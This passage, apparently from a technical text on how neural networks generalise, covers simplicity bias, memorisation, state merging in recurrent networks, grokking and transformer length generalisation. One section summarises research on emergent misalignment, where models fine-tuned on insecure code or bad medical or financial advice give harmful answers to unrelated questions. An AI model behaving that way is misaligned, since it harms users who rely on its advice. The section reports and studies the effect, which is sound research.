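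Harshay Shah and colleagues found an extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, so either half of the image was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied only on the digit. When Shah's team randomised the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs still determined the label. The MDL account predicts that more data of the same kind would not help. A rule that uses the photograph takes more bits to state and saves no bits in encoding the labels, so the digit rule gives a shorter total description however large N becomes.

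The same can happen with strings, as in the earlier example of a flawed generator whose positive strings nearly all ended in aa. More strings from that generator would not help, but a few positive strings with aa only near the beginning would expose the mistake.

### When memorising lowers the error

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorising, which we have so far treated as a failure to learn, can be necessary for the lowest possible error. Many datasets contain a large number of rare cases, each appearing only once or twice in the training data. A learner cannot tell whether such an example is a mistake or the only example of a real category.

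Suppose 1,000 rare kinds each make up one in 10,000 examples, or 10% of the data in total. In a training set of 10,000, about 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once. Together, those 368 kinds make up about 3.7% of new examples. If a learner treats their single training examples as noise and its general rule gets half of the new ones wrong, its error rises by about 1.8 percentage points. A learner that memorises the single examples can avoid most of this error if it recognises new examples of the same kinds.

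Memorising a false label does little harm if it affects only examples very similar to the mislabelled one. This may often be true of images, but not of a small automaton, where many strings share each state. In the earlier parity sample, one false label for 00 led RPNI to build a machine that was wrong on half of all long strings. A target such as parity also has no genuine exceptions to memorise. Feldman's argument therefore supports tolerating some memorising when the data contain many rare kinds of example, but not when we have good reason to expect a single small rule.

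### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

Language models also have to generalise from examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced it with other datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine would fit the medical data just as well as one that gives bad advice about everything.

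In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that training tends towards the broad solution because it is easier to reach. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they based this on measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights gives a low training loss, and stable if disturbing the weights raises the loss only slightly. Although neither measure is a direct count of bits, Wilson points out that weights that tolerate disturbance are easier to compress, so a stable solution is also simpler in the MDL sense.

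Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved clearly better on other questions. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but it is weak evidence because all the runs may have reached essentially the same solution.

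Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the models learn one general rule of bad behaviour. They used the original model's internal vectors to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The further a question was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had learned to behave badly everywhere would not show this pattern.

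Li and colleagues also tested the effect of data format by rewriting advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. The change in format alone reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. They then tested an earlier claim that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share one internal direction for misbehaviour. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%.

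*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to surface details. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misbehaviour almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length. If format and length can change the outcome this much, a finding that the broad solution is simpler may hold only for the datasets researchers used.

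## How recurrent networks come to merge states

A bias towards simple functions helps explain why a network predicts well on new strings that resemble its training strings, but not how recurrent networks trained on short parity strings could classify strings a thousand times as long. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation is that gradient descent, under the right conditions, merges the network's internal states much as RPNI merges the states of a prefix tree.

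### From a tree to a finite machine

The network in this experiment had one layer of 100 units, whose values make up its internal, or hidden, vector. It used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. van Rossem and Saxe trained it on all binary strings of up to 10 symbols, about 2,000 in total, using SGD to minimise the squared error over 1,000 passes through the data. They started with small weights and used no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

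They extracted an automaton from the network after each pass. The network's hidden vector after reading a training string counts as a state. Two almost identical vectors count as the same state, because any further symbols will lead both to nearly the same place. To find a transition, they gave the network one more symbol and checked which state it reached.

At first, the small random weights gave almost the same vector for every string, so the automaton had only a few states with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data, like a prefix tree. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. The error on longer strings, which had hardly changed while the network was fitting the data, then fell suddenly at every length, because a finite automaton uses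 the same transitions however long the string is.

The final automaton had far more than two states, but minimising it gave exactly the two-state parity machine. This is the kind of argument about internal states that the exact standard requires, except that the vectors counted as one state are only almost equal, and small differences could add up over a long string. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that a network whose recurrent state drifts with length can fit short inputs and still fail on longer ones. Correct answers at 10,000 symbols make such drift unlikely here but don't rule it out.

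### Why nearby vectors move together

In a space with 100 dimensions, different strings are very unlikely to end up at the same vector by chance. The explanation for merging relies on continuity, meaning that nearby vectors give similar outputs. Suppose the strings 10 and 01 have nearby hidden vectors. Both have an odd number of 1s, so both should give 1, but the network outputs 1 for 01 and only 0.7 for 10. Moving the vector for 10 towards the vector for 01 brings its output closer to 1, so gradient descent can reduce the error by moving the two vectors together.

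It can also reduce the error by changing the output map (the function that turns a hidden vector into a prediction) so that both positions give 1. A simplified version of van Rossem and Saxe's equations shows which change dominates. Let d be the distance between the two vectors and s the slope of the output map between them, so that the two outputs differ by d × s. If the targets are equal, training has to bring this product to zero, either by shrinking d, which merges the states, or by shrinking s, which makes their outputs equal but leaves the states apart.

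Gradient descent shrinks the distance d and the slope s at the same time. If both have the same learning rate, d² and s² fall by equal amounts, so the smaller one reaches zero first. Starting from d² = 1 and s² = 4, the distance reaches zero and the states merge. With these values swapped, the slope reaches zero first and the vectors stay apart, with d² = 3.

More training data favours merging. The strings 10 and 01 are also prefixes of longer training strings, so their hidden vectors affect the predictions for 100 and 010, for 101 and 011, and so on. If the data contain N continuations of both prefixes, we can treat each continuation as having its own output map. Each map contributes only 1/N of the average error, so it changes N times more slowly, while the two hidden vectors respond to all N continuations. d² therefore falls N times as fast as the average s². With N = 8, the pair that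 started at d² = 4 and s² = 1 merges after all, because d² reaches zero when the average s² has fallen only to 0.5.

### The merger condition

The full equations also cover pairs with different targets. They predict that the squared distance between the two vectors will settle at

½A + √(¼A² + B²),

where

A = d₀² − N(τ_y/τ_h)·s₀²

and

B² = N(τ_y/τ_h) × (mean squared difference between the targets).

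Here d₀ is the initial distance, s₀² is the initial squared slope averaged over the N continuations, and 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the learning rates of the hidden vectors and the output maps.

If the targets differ on even one shared continuation, B and the final distance are both positive, so the states don't fully merge. If the targets always agree, B is zero, and the final squared distance is A if A is positive and zero otherwise. So two states merge when their targets agree on all shared continuations and A is negative.

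To see when A is negative, suppose that with the initial weights, reading a symbol shrinks the distance between hidden vectors by an average factor G, which is less than 1. After prefixes of at least m symbols, the initial squared distance is roughly proportional to Gᵐ. Reading a continuation shrinks differences further, so the squared slope is roughly proportional to Gⁿ for a continuation of n symbols. A is then negative when Gᵐ, times some constant, is less than N·Gⁿ, times another constant. Dividing by Gᵐ and combining the constants into C gives the second half of the merger condition:

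C < N·G^(n−m).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of continuations that the training set contains for both prefixes |
| m | length of the shorter prefix |
| n | length of the shortest continuation, which is 0 if the prefixes themselves have labels |
| G | average factor by which reading one symbol initially shrinks distances between hidden vectors |
| C | an unknown constant that depends on the network's architecture |

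When n = 0, the right-hand side is N/Gᵐ, so more data and smaller initial weights both make merging more likely. For example, if the training set contains all strings of up to 10 symbols, two prefixes of length m share 2^(11−m) − 1 continuations, including the empty one. The last three columns below give N/Gᵐ for three values of G.

| Prefix length m | Continuations N | G = 0.9 | G = 0.5 | G = 0.1 |
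|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 511 | 631 | 2,044 | 51,100 |
| 5 | 63 | 107 | 2,016 | 6.3 million |
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 1,792 | 700 million |

If C were 10,000, none of these pairs would merge with G = 0.9 or 0.5, and all of them could merge with G = 0.1. With very small weights, longer prefixes merge more easily even though they share fewer continuations.

van Rossem and Saxe checked these predictions by varying the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set. With too little data or weights that were too large, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols stayed at chance. On the other side of a sharp boundary it jumped to 100%. As predicted, pairs began to merge only when both prefixes were long enough.

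In all 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that had merged, the two strings led to the same outputs under every possible continuation. Since parity has only two classes of strings, merging that ignored the labels would have got about half of the pairs wrong.

### Why the tree comes first

The equations above cannot explain why the network builds a tree before it merges states, because in them the distance between two vectors with the same targets never grows. Van Rossem and Saxe wrote a fuller version with nine variables, in which the two vectors can move at different speeds, so the faster one can move away from the other before they meet.

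The difference in speed comes from the length of the strings. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every symbol, so a change in those weights can move the vector of a longer string more times. In the experiment, merging pairs were more likely to separate first if their strings differed more in length. The later fall in the number of states came entirely from pairs that had separated and then merged. The average distance between vectors grew throughout training, so this fall was not a side effect of all the vectors moving closer together.

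### How this differs from RPNI

In both RPNI and a network, two prefixes cannot merge if a shared continuation gives them opposite labels. RPNI can merge them whenever there is no such conflict, but a network also requires N·G^(n−m) to exceed C. In a network, the number of shared continuations therefore acts as evidence for a merge, somewhat like the score in EDSM.

Networks also merge prefixes in a different order from RPNI, which starts with the shortest. A network merges long prefixes most easily and may never merge short ones, even if they are equivalent. Some pairs of long prefixes also stayed separate in the experiment, possibly because their vectors never came close enough to interact.

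This process does not search for the smallest automaton. Once its automaton is finite, the network can handle inputs of every length, and redundant states don't affect its answers. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) presents a different theory that also allows several hidden states to represent one state of the task, and the network can cycle among them. Counting hidden states can therefore greatly overstate the complexity of the learned rule unless we minimise the extracted automaton first.

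The network also lacks a guarantee like the one RPNI has for characteristic samples. van Rossem and Saxe argue that once the learned automaton is finite, it must match the target if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the target's number of states. That length is generally too short, because the learned automaton may have many redundant states. If the learned automaton has k states and the target has c, agreement on all strings up to length k + c − 2 proves that they are equivalent, but agreement up to some shorter lengths does not.

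The problem is clearest for the longest training strings. Suppose the target accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. Two 10-symbol strings, one with a single 1 and the other with two, are both negative, and if the training data stop at length 10, they share only the empty continuation. The merger condition therefore allows them to merge, although adding another 1 to each would give them different labels. Parity avoids this problem because the label alone identifies the correct state.

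### How far the theory reaches

The theory models only two hidden vectors at a time, without the effects of the others. It assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector and output map freely, although they share the same weights. It also leaves out noise and regularisation, and assumes that the training data contain the same continuations for both prefixes. Because C is unknown, the merger condition predicts which changes will encourage merging but not exactly when merging will start.

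The approach comes from *When Representations Align* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers on networks in general. It notes that the equations for two nearby points are the same as those for a two-layer linear network. The linear approximation held up well in the parity experiment. For pairs that merged, the next term in the approximation was on average at least ten times smaller than the linear one.

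van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on random automata with between one and seven states. They report results similar to those for parity, with a tree followed by merging. Replacing ReLU with another activation function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), gave similar results too, as did adding a jump to the output map, although training was then noisier. These tests used small targets, so they do not show that merging would find a machine with hundreds of states.

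In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), ordinary recurrent networks trained on strings of 16 symbols stayed above 96% accuracy on strings of up to 64 symbols in three tasks that require tracking a state.

But the mechanism depends on the architecture more than the theory suggests. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix that depends on the current symbol. Many designs also add a term that depends on that symbol. Networks with this term fitted strings of length 32 but failed on longer ones, while networks without it learned the exact automaton and stayed correct up to length 512. In 18 of 20 runs with networks of the smallest sufficient width, switching off the added term after training made them generalise exactly. A network can therefore contain the right automaton and still give wrong answers because another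 part of the network interferes.

### Extracting automata by merging hidden states

Merrill and Tsilivis used state merging to extract an automaton from a trained network. The method runs the network on a few hundred short strings and records the label and hidden vector for every prefix. It builds a prefix tree from the labels, then merges two states if they have the same label and their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Direction is compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, with a usual threshold of 0.99. The method then minimises the resulting automaton. Unlike query-based extraction with L*, it needs no equivalence queries.

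They tested it on the seven Tomita languages, which Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. The state counts below exclude any rejecting state the machine can never leave.

| Language | Strings of a's and b's that belong to it | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strings with no b | 1 |
| 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 2 |
| 3 | strings in which an odd number of a's is always followed by an even number of b's | 4 |
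| 4 | strings that do not contain aaa | 3 |
| 5 | strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | strings whose numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | any number of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's | 4 |

Each language had its own simple recurrent network, with 100 tanh units, trained on 100,000 strings of length 100. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings of length 200. Using 300 strings, the method extracted the correct DFA in every run for languages 1 to 6 and in three of five runs for language 7, where its accuracy averaged 99.6%. Clustering the hidden vectors instead also worked for the first six languages, but was only 57% accurate on language 7.

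For language 2, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.99 the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. A strict threshold is safer because minimisation can't separate states that the method has wrongly merged.

Networks can also merge states that the smallest DFA keeps separate. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) describes a network trained on a language with a six-state DFA, where the hidden vectors for two of the six states had merged into a single group.

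Merrill and Tsilivis then looked at what happens when training continues past perfect accuracy, which their networks reached within one or two epochs (passes through the training data). The number of states in the extracted automaton, before minimisation, tended to fall for languages 1 to 6, with some sudden rises along the way. For language 6, the networks after 2 and 20 epochs had the same accuracy, but extraction needed far fewer strings to recover the right DFA from the later one.

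They speculate that growing weights cause this merging. The tanh function keeps each unit's value between −1 and 1, and larger weights push the values towards these limits. If every unit were exactly at −1 or 1, the network could have only finitely many states and would be a DFA. This can't explain the merging in van Rossem and Saxe's main experiment, which used ReLU, because ReLU has no upper limit. The merging may therefore have different causes in the two experiments.

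### Delayed generalisation

In both experiments, the network's internal states kept changing after it had fitted the training data. A more pronounced delay occurs in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to predict new ones correctly.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known example, the network saw half the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and had to fill in the rest. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the missing entries hardly improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. Unlike the parity experiment, this one didn't test longer inputs, because the missing entries came from the same finite table.

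One explanation relies on weight decay, the penalty on large weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network contains two mechanisms, one that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising mechanism develops faster, but the generalising one can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once both exist, weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the generalising one. The argument resembles MDL, with the size of the weights in place of bits, because memorising requires larger weights with each new example, while a general rule does not.

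This implies a critical amount of data, below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking a network that had already generalised and training it further on a much smaller part of the data. Its test accuracy fell back to a poor level, although the smaller set contained no new or contradictory examples. Another network, trained on close to the critical amount, improved late in training but reached only 83% test accuracy. The researchers had predicted both effects, so these results strongly support the explanation.

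*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found similar competition in a network that did not read its input symbol by symbol. Each input had 40 binary values, and the label was the parity of three of them, whose positions the network had to learn. Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on many of its 1,000 hidden neurons. Afterwards, six or eight were enough to reproduce its predictions. Its training also used weight decay.

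But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the run that took nearly a million steps, and neither did van Rossem and Saxe. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation that doesn't rely on a penalty. In "lazy" training, a network fits the data while hardly changing its internal features, whereas in "rich" training it learns new features suited to the task. They argue that grokking happens when a network starts in the lazy regime with features that suit the task poorly, and has enough data to generalise eventually but not straight away.

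This is the closest match to the parity experiment, where networks with large initial weights kept a tree and those with small ones merged their states. Van Rossem and Saxe note the resemblance, but the delay has a different cause in their networks, where the tree phase comes from pairs of vectors drifting at different speeds. Merrill and Tsilivis's result on the Tomita languages isn't grokking in the usual sense, because their networks had perfect accuracy on longer strings before their states merged further.

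Grokking has no agreed general explanation (*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, 2026). It is still unclear whether changes in the size of the weights cause the delay in generalisation or only accompany it (*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, 2025). The delay may have several causes, since different causes can produce similar learning curves (*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, 2026).

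In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in a simpler model, linear regression with weight decay, and bounded how long it lasts. They also showed that suitable training settings can remove the delay. So a network that has only memorised its examples may still generalise with more training, but if more labels are available, adding them may save far more time than it takes. In one of the tasks that Power and colleagues studied, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

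## Transformers: when a small automaton is hard to learn

Parity needs only two states, and a recurrent network trained on short strings can classify parity strings of 10,000 symbols, as we saw. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, fail at the same task. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained several kinds of network on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On parity, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM scored 100%. Two transformers with different ways of representing symbol positions both scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

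If transformers preferred rules with few states, parity would be one of the easiest languages for them. Their bias must favour something else.

### Sensitivity

A transformer processes a string in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, which is called attention, and passes the result through a small network. If a position spreads its weights evenly over n symbols, changing one symbol moves the average by only about 1/n. Such averaging suits a majority vote, where one symbol rarely changes the answer, but not parity, where flipping any one symbol reverses it.

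Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this difference by average sensitivity. This is the number of positions in a string where flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all binary strings of length n. The table compares three rules on strings of 101 symbols.

| Rule | States in the smallest DFA | Average sensitivity | Do transformers learn it well? |
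|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | 2 | 101 | no |
| First symbol is a 1 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| More 1s than 0s | no DFA exists | about 8 | yes |

Transformers can represent parity. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that layer normalisation makes this possible. It divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it can magnify a difference of size 1/n, where n is the input length, enough to determine the answer. But they found that training did not reach this solution.

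Hahn and Rofin prove that any such solution needs more and more magnification as strings get longer. Let S be the average sensitivity, M² the average squared magnification from layer normalisation, and H the number of attention averages that each layer computes in parallel. Then

C·M² ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n,

where C grows with the size of the network's weights. For parity, S equals n, so the right-hand side rises about sevenfold between length 100 and length 10,000. Either the weights or the magnification must grow to match. For majority, S grows only like √n and the bound never rises.

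Heavy magnification makes a network fragile. Suppose we change all the weights slightly in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin show that on long enough strings, the expected squared change in a yes-or-no output (coded as +1 or −1) is at least S/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, S/n is 1, the same change as if every output had become 0, which would erase the answer. For the other two rules in the table, S/n falls towards zero as strings get longer, so the bound does not imply such damage.

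The weight settings that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated points, surrounded by settings that compute something much less sensitive. Hahn and Rofin argue that gradient descent is unlikely to find them. The theorem describes only the settings near a solution, not the path that training takes, but their experiments agree with it. The loss around the parity solutions became steeper as the training strings got longer, while the loss around the majority solutions hardly changed.

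Sensitivity depends on how many positions matter, so the parity of three fixed positions has a sensitivity of 3 at any input length. Transformers learn such rules well.

### Shortcuts

A transformer can still fit parity on strings of limited length. A DFA takes 50 steps to read 50 symbols, but a four-layer transformer has four rounds of computation whatever the length, so it has to reach the final state without processing the symbols one at a time. Bingbin Liu and colleagues called such methods shortcuts in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023).

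One shortcut combines symbols in pairs. In parity, a 0 leaves the state alone and a 1 switches it. Two neighbouring symbols together also do one or the other, so we can combine pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 50 symbols in six rounds. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, cite proofs that transformers can follow any DFA if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For many DFAs, including parity, a fixed number of layers is enough.

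An even shallower shortcut for parity counts the 1s by averaging and then looks up whether the count is even. If the training strings have at most 50 symbols, the lookup table needs 51 entries, for counts from 0 to 50. This table is far smaller than a table of all the strings, and it correctly labels new strings of up to 50 symbols. But training never sets the entry for a count of 51. A network that works this way has memorised a table of counts, though it gives the same results as the two-state rule when tested at the training length.

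Trained networks need not use exactly this shortcut. But according to Yang, Veseli and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' experiments confirmed that transformers may learn a regular language up to a fixed length and then fail on longer strings.

### A small language for counting

Average sensitivity does not identify every hard language. One example is the language of strings over the letters a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is a b. A DFA needs two states to recognise it, one for "the last such letter was a b" and one for everything else. In a long random string, there are on average at most about 1.5 positions where changing the letter can change the answer, so the sensitivity is very low. Yet Yang, Veseli and colleagues note that transformers have trouble generalising to longer strings on this language.

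C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, has proved a better guide. It is a small programming language in which every line has a value at each position of the string. A line can test the current symbol, count the positions so far where an earlier line was true, compare sums of such counts with a constant, and combine tests with "and" and "not". The language has no loops, and a line cannot look up the previous symbol or compute the remainder when a count is divided by 2. A program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

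The language (ab)*, for example, consists of strings that repeat ab any number of times. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for nested brackets, and the following program is a version of it.

1. level = number of a's so far − number of b's so far
2. fine = level is 0 or 1
3. faults = number of positions so far where "fine" is false
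4. accept = faults is 0 and level is 0

On the string abba, which is not in the language, the lines have these values.

| Symbol read | level | fine | faults | accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 0 | no |
| b | 0 | yes | 0 | yes |
| b | −1 | no | 1 | no |
| a | 0 | yes | 1 | no |

The level returns to 0 at the end, but the count still includes the fault at the third symbol. The program works for strings of any length. If we let the level range from 0 to 4 in line 2, the program recognises brackets nested up to four deep, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one.

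An attention layer can compute such counts because it averages over positions, and the share of positions where something is true is an average. Parity has no C-RASP program, because a program can test whether a count is 0, 2 or 4, but it would need a separate test for every even number, and a finite program cannot list them all.

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer generalises to longer inputs on a task if and only if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a related programming language. Xinting Huang and colleagues made this idea precise in 2025. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues summarise the result as a proof that an idealised training procedure generalises to all lengths on exactly the languages that have C-RASP programs. Real transformers are trained by gradient descent instead, so for them the claim is still a hypothesis.

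### Two similar languages with different outcomes

Yang, Veseli and colleagues compare (ab+bbaa)*, the strings made by joining copies of ab and bbaa in any order, with (ab+aabb)*, which uses ab and aabb. The smallest DFA for (ab+bbaa)* has six states and the one for (ab+aabb)* has five, each including a rejecting state that the machine never leaves. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalise to longer strings for the six-state language but not for the five-state one.

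The level from the program above helps explain this. In (ab+aabb)*, the level is 1 after the first a of a block and again after aab. Either letter may follow the first a, but only b may follow aab. If a string begins with a and continues with any mixture of the pieces ba and baab, the level returns to 1 after each piece, and only the last piece determines whether another a is allowed. The number of pieces of each kind is not enough to determine which came last. The language with the neutral letter e poses the same difficulty.

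In (ab+bbaa)*, the level is −1 both after the first b of a bbaa block and after bba. Two counts are enough to tell these cases apart, because every drop to −1 has to continue to −2. Let p be the number of b's that have brought the level to −1, and q the number that have brought it to −2. After the first b of a block, p is one more than q, and after bba they are equal. A C-RASP program can require that the level stays between −2 and 1, that q never exceeds p, and that p equals q whenever the level is 0. It accepts if these conditions have held at every position and the level ends at 0. The same comparison fails for (ab+aabb)*, because some rises to 1 continue to 2 and others don't, so the difference between the counts can be any size.

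The number of states is no guide to which languages have a program.

| Language | States in the smallest DFA | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | 2 | no |
| Last letter other than e is b | 2 | no |
| (ab)* | 3 | yes |
| (ab+aabb)* | 5 | no |
| (ab+bbaa)* | 6 | yes |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 14 | yes |

Yang, Veseli and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different ways strings can act on the states of the smallest DFA. That number can be much larger than the number of states (up to 3,125 for a five-state DFA), but the check is practical for small machines. Someone who already knows the target language could use it to check whether a transformer is a sensible choice.

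### The test on 125 languages

Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 125 regular languages, some from earlier papers and the rest randomly generated. For each language they sampled 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, used 80% of them to train GPT-2-style transformers, and tested the transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program, but fell sharply on the others, usually soon after length 50.

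With ten times as many training strings for 100 of the languages, the transformers succeeded and failed on the same ones. The pattern also held for 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols.

These results depend on how they chose the networks. For each language, they tried 54 combinations of size and learning rate, and more if none fitted the training lengths perfectly. Of the combinations that fitted perfectly, they kept the one most accurate on the longest test strings. They then trained networks with those settings from up to 1,000 random starting points, until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five.

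Because this selection favours success, the good results show that some transformer can generalise on these languages, not that a typical training run will. The failures are stronger evidence, because even a search that used the test strings found no network that generalised. The averages over the five runs showed the same split, so the successes are unlikely to have been single lucky runs.

The task was also easier than learning from a labelled sample. The network had to give the DFA's current state after every symbol, so its training data showed directly which prefixes lead to the same state, whereas a label for the whole string gives only one bit. Yang, Veseli and colleagues discuss a study by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell that used positive and negative strings and found that transformers failed outside a class narrower than C-RASP. That study tested only three languages that are in C-RASP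 but outside the narrower class, so the disagreement may come from the choice of languages, the task or both.

Pert and colleagues provide some evidence on single labels, since their networks predicted one output for each whole string. They tested a transformer with ALiBi, a scheme that weakens attention to distant symbols. Brackets of any limited depth have a C-RASP program, but the transformer's accuracy fell from 100% for depth 2 to 96.0% for depth 4, 89.7% for depth 8 and 84.4% for depth 12. With training strings of at most 40 symbols, the existence of a program was not enough for the transformer to learn the deeper languages fully.

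The 125-language study also left out positional encodings, which give most transformers the position of each symbol. Its networks could detect order only because each position attends to itself and earlier positions. They also could not read the newest symbol directly, because they made each prediction at a separator placed after that symbol. With positional encodings, a transformer can check neighbouring symbols, so it can handle other languages. Yang, Veseli and colleagues did not use MLRegTest because many of its languages depend on short substrings, which C-RASP cannot check without positions. The earlier example, the language of strings that contain aa, depends on such a substring.

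Positional encodings can also hurt performance. One of Pert and colleagues' tasks was to report a string's first symbol, which should be easy judging by its sensitivity. The ALiBi transformer scored 56.0% on longer strings with a two-letter alphabet, where guessing gives about 50%. ALiBi favours nearby symbols, so it is poorly suited to a rule about the beginning of the string.

### How long the training strings must be

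A learner that returns the smallest consistent DFA needs all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols for an n-state target. Chen and colleagues looked for similar guarantees for a learner that returns the simplest C-RASP program. If the program does not nest one count inside another, strings of length proportional to T² are enough, where T measures the size of the constants in the program. For a restricted class of programs with two levels of counting, the required length grows as a power of T, and the exponent grows with the number of counts.

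Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that no computable bound exists for programs with two levels of counting in general. This is because, as with context-free grammars, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. A C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve a given polynomial equation in whole numbers. This program rejects every string exactly when the equation has no solution, so checking whether it is equivalent to a program that always rejects would show whether the equation can be solved. The 1970 solution to Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can do this for all such equations.

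This statement concerns the worst programs of each size, and many useful programs are far from the worst. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mention (ab)* as a language for which fairly short strings are enough.

Computable bounds exist again if we limit the precision of the arithmetic. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that transformers with a fixed number of bits for every value can recognise exactly the languages that have programs in a fragment of C-RASP, where programs may add counts but not subtract them. For this fragment, strings of exponential length in the size of the program are enough, and some programs need strings that long. No program in the fragment recognises (ab)*, so no fixed-precision transformer recognises it at every length, even one with near-perfect accuracy up to 500 symbols.

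Zetzsche and colleagues show that the learner does not need to see every string of exponential length, of which there are doubly exponentially many. Any two different programs in the fragment disagree on some very repetitive string, which has a short description such as "a, 1,000 times, then b". A sample of exponential size can cover all strings with descriptions this short.

They use this result to explain a puzzle about parity with a limit, the language of strings whose number of a's is even and at most 2k. Its C-RASP program lists the allowed numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k, so the program's size grows in proportion to k and the sample bound is exponential in k. A program for "more than k a's" only needs to contain the number k, which takes about log k digits, so its sample bound is polynomial in k. For k = 64, the DFA has 130 states for parity with a limit and 66 for "more than k a's".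 Parity without the limit has a DFA with only two states, but no C-RASP program of any size.

Zetzsche and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on labelled strings for several values of k. On strings two to three times as long as those in training, accuracy for "more than k a's" never fell below 93.8%. For limited parity, it was nearly perfect at k = 2, then fell to 93.1% at k = 4, 84.2% at k = 8 and 74.2% at k = 64.

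The difference is clear, but it supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. The exponential bound is an upper limit on the sample needed, as Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not test whether much larger samples would help. The test set also seems to be a poor test of parity. They say that half of the negative strings have an odd number of a's, drawn from the whole possible range, so most of these strings also contain more a's than the language allows. By my calculation, a network that ignored parity and checked only this limit would score about 99% at k = 2 and about 97% at k = 8. The near-perfect score at k = 2 therefore does not establish that the network had learned parity, and the score at k = 8 is lower than a network that ignored parity would get.

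Longer training strings can help more than larger networks. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights were trained to add 15-digit numbers, and all failed on 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did carry over to 60-digit ones.

### Recurrence, written steps and pretraining

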